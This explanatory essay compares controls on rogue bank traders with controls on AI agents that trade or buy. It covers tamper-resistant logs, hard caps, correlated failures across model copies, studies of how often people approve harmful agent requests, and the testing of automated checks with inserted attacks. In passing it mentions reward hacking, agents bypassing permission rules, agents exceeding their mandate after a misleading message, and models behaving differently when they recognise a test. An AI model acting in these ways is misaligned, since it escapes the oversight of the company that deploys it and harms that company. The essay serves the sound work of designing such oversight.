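Each row is safer than the one above it, but none is completely safe. Hossain and colleagues assume that an attacker can't modify the user's rules, the recorder or the program that blocks actions, so their results apply only where that is true. A company can make tampering harder by keeping two records under separate control and stopping the agent whenever they disagree, since a false entry would then have to match in both. This is probably enough for an agent that orders office supplies. It becomes less reassuring as agents get better at hacking, and permission rules can't fix that because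 an agent that breaks in can bypass them.

### Prison and bonuses

Some controls on traders work because traders fear losing their bonus, career or freedom. Such controls may have no effect on an AI agent, which has none of these to lose.

Fear of prison may well prevent many breaches by traders, even though it didn't deter the ones who were convicted. Adoboli began hiding trades in December 2008, eleven months after Société Générale discovered what Kerviel had done. Such cases are often cited as evidence that the threat doesn't work, but they are weak evidence because inquiries never examine the traders it did deter.

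A hard limit works whether or not a trader fears being caught. Most of the banks' limits were soft, however, and a soft limit works only on someone who cares about being caught. A company that gives an AI agent a written limit and a warning message has copied the part of the banks' system that relies most on people worrying about their careers.

An agent also has no bonus, so it lacks one of the traders' motives, but it may have a target that works in a similar way. The Financial Stability Board's June draft lists reward hacking, in which a system finds a shortcut to a high score without doing what its designers wanted, among the causes of agents' errors. The manager who sets the target and the cap has a bonus, so the company can still hold that person responsible.

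### Speed and many copies

It took years to discover most of the large trading frauds, while Knight Capital's faulty program lost its money within an hour:

| Case | Loss | Time until it ended | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daiwa | $1.1bn | About 11 years | $0.3m a day |
| Allfirst | $691m | About 5 years | $0.4m a day |
| Barings | £827m | 2 years and 8 months | £0.9m a day |
| UBS | $2.3bn | Almost 3 years | $2.3m a day |
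| Knight Capital | More than $460m | About 45 minutes | $10m a minute |

The averages make the frauds look steadier than they were, since Barings lost at least £200m on a single day. But in the first four cases, a daily comparison with a record that the trader couldn't alter would have exposed the false entries long before the losses reached their final size. At Knight, even an hourly comparison would have come too late. An agent can work at Knight's speed, so compulsory leave and month-end checks are poor models for controlling it, and the pre-trade check is a better one.

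A second problem is that copies of one model can all fail at once. Suppose a company has 50 purchasing agents, each with a cap of €2,000, and each has a 1 percent chance in any month of wrongly spending the whole amount. The expected loss is 50 × 0.01 × €2,000 = €1,000 a month. If the agents fail independently, as 50 separate employees might, the company loses more than €6,000 in only about one month in 600. If they are copies of one model and the same misleading message fools all of them, the expected loss is the same, but the company loses €100,000 in one month in 100.

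A company can limit its worst month by putting its agents under a shared cap, but nobody can set such a cap across companies. Breeden fears that agents responding alike to the same trigger could make market falls worse. The Bank of England is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design cause this.

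Some evidence suggests that different models don't act alike. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes Alpha Arena, a set of contests in which eight models traded American technology shares. Under the same instructions, Alibaba's model Qwen made 1,418 trades and Grok 4.20 made 158. The contests weren't rigorous, and they don't show how copies of a single model would behave.

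### What is a human approval worth?

Tight caps also make an agent less useful. If a purchasing agent has to ask about every order, it saves its user little time, and a user who gets 50 requests a day may stop reading them. The banks' back offices suffered from this kind of alarm fatigue, and studies from 2026 have measured how well people judge the requests of AI agents:

| Study | What people saw | Harmful or unauthorized requests they approved |
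|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An ordinary permission prompt | 86.4% |
| Yan | A plain-language description of each action | 40.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description | 55.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The exact details of the action | 43.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The details, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% |

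The rates aren't directly comparable because the requests differed. In Yan's study, 34 people without a software background approved or refused each of a simulated assistant's 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One of the seven, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, would have done little harm, and 88 percent approved it. Only 21 percent approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

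Anthropic ran a larger test and got a worse result. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on programming tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, and the automated check blocked 937. The testers caught only six that the check had let through, so requiring both would have stopped 943. Testers refused about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

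Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default, and the testers may have cared less than real users would because they were not protecting their own work. The company also reports that its real users approve 97 percent of prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention because most requests are harmless, but the same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits for approval. They are apparently more attentive when judging a whole plan than a single command.

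Many users avoid permission prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue more than growing trust. One person it quotes refused several requests, saw the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary.

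Yan found that letting people set rules in advance, which should reduce the number of prompts, also weakened protection. Another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they approved 67 percent of the unauthorized actions they were asked about. They blocked about 40 percent of all unauthorized actions, compared with 60 percent for people who had to decide on everything. The study simulated a single day, and most of the group were probably using such rules for the first time.

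Better information helped people reject unsafe requests in Hossain and colleagues' study, in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions. People approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests when they saw a short description and 29 of 120 when they saw a summary of consequences. They also approved fewer legitimate requests, 103 of 120 instead of 110, and their median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the extra gain from the summary could have been due to chance.

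Like Breeden, the FSB doubts that people can check everything. Its draft refers to the "impracticality of real-time human monitoring" as firms use more agents.

St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that traders doubt agents will replace them soon, because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an interest in believing this, but the Alpha Arena results support it. The eight models together lost about a third of their money, and only six of the 32 results were profits. Breeden says trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Agents are more common elsewhere in finance. TechCentral (2026) cites a survey in which 52 percent of respondents from the sector reported using them, though more than half of those did so only in pilots.

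The evidence is strong against relying mainly on human approval, but much weaker against hard caps, which work without anyone reading a prompt. Reducing the number of prompts would not be enough, because Anthropic's testers missed about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A company would do better to use caps and prohibitions for most cases and give the person who decides the rest the facts and time to judge them. But if that person can raise a cap with one click, the cap has the same weakness as an approval prompt.

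### Why agents may be easier to limit

In some respects, a company has more control over an agent than a bank has over a trader. European banks objected that compulsory leave for traders might conflict with labour law, but a company can withdraw an agent's credentials at any moment and give its work to another agent while someone examines the records.

Those records can also be much fuller. Société Générale's inspectors had to reconstruct Kerviel's scheme from trading data and e-mails. A company can store every message an agent received and every request it made, and then replay the events, which nobody could do with Leeson's trading in January 1995. Suppose a purchasing agent exceeds its mandate after a supplier sends it a confusing message. Staff can start copies of the agent from the moment before the message arrived, in a test system that places no real orders. If 40 of 50 copies exceed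 the mandate with the message and only two of 50 do without it, the message is the likely cause.

Recorded sessions also make it easier to test the checks. Banks were wary of planting invented trades in live systems to see whether staff would find them. Anthropic avoided that risk by having Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert invented attacks into recordings of real programming sessions. The automated check missed 12 percent of the attacks at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic had seen some of these attacks by then, but in a set it had never seen, the improved check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed.

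A replay doesn't always give the same answer. Yan had a language model classify 20 software tools by what they could do, ten times each. The ten clear cases got the same labels every time, but for half of the ten difficult ones, the label for the type of action varied between runs. Staff have to run a replay many times, and they learn how often an agent does something without necessarily learning why. The developer may also have withdrawn the model by then, or the agent may behave differently because it recognizes a test. Breeden cites evidence that some models do. None of this affects the original log, which is enough to establish that a breach took place.
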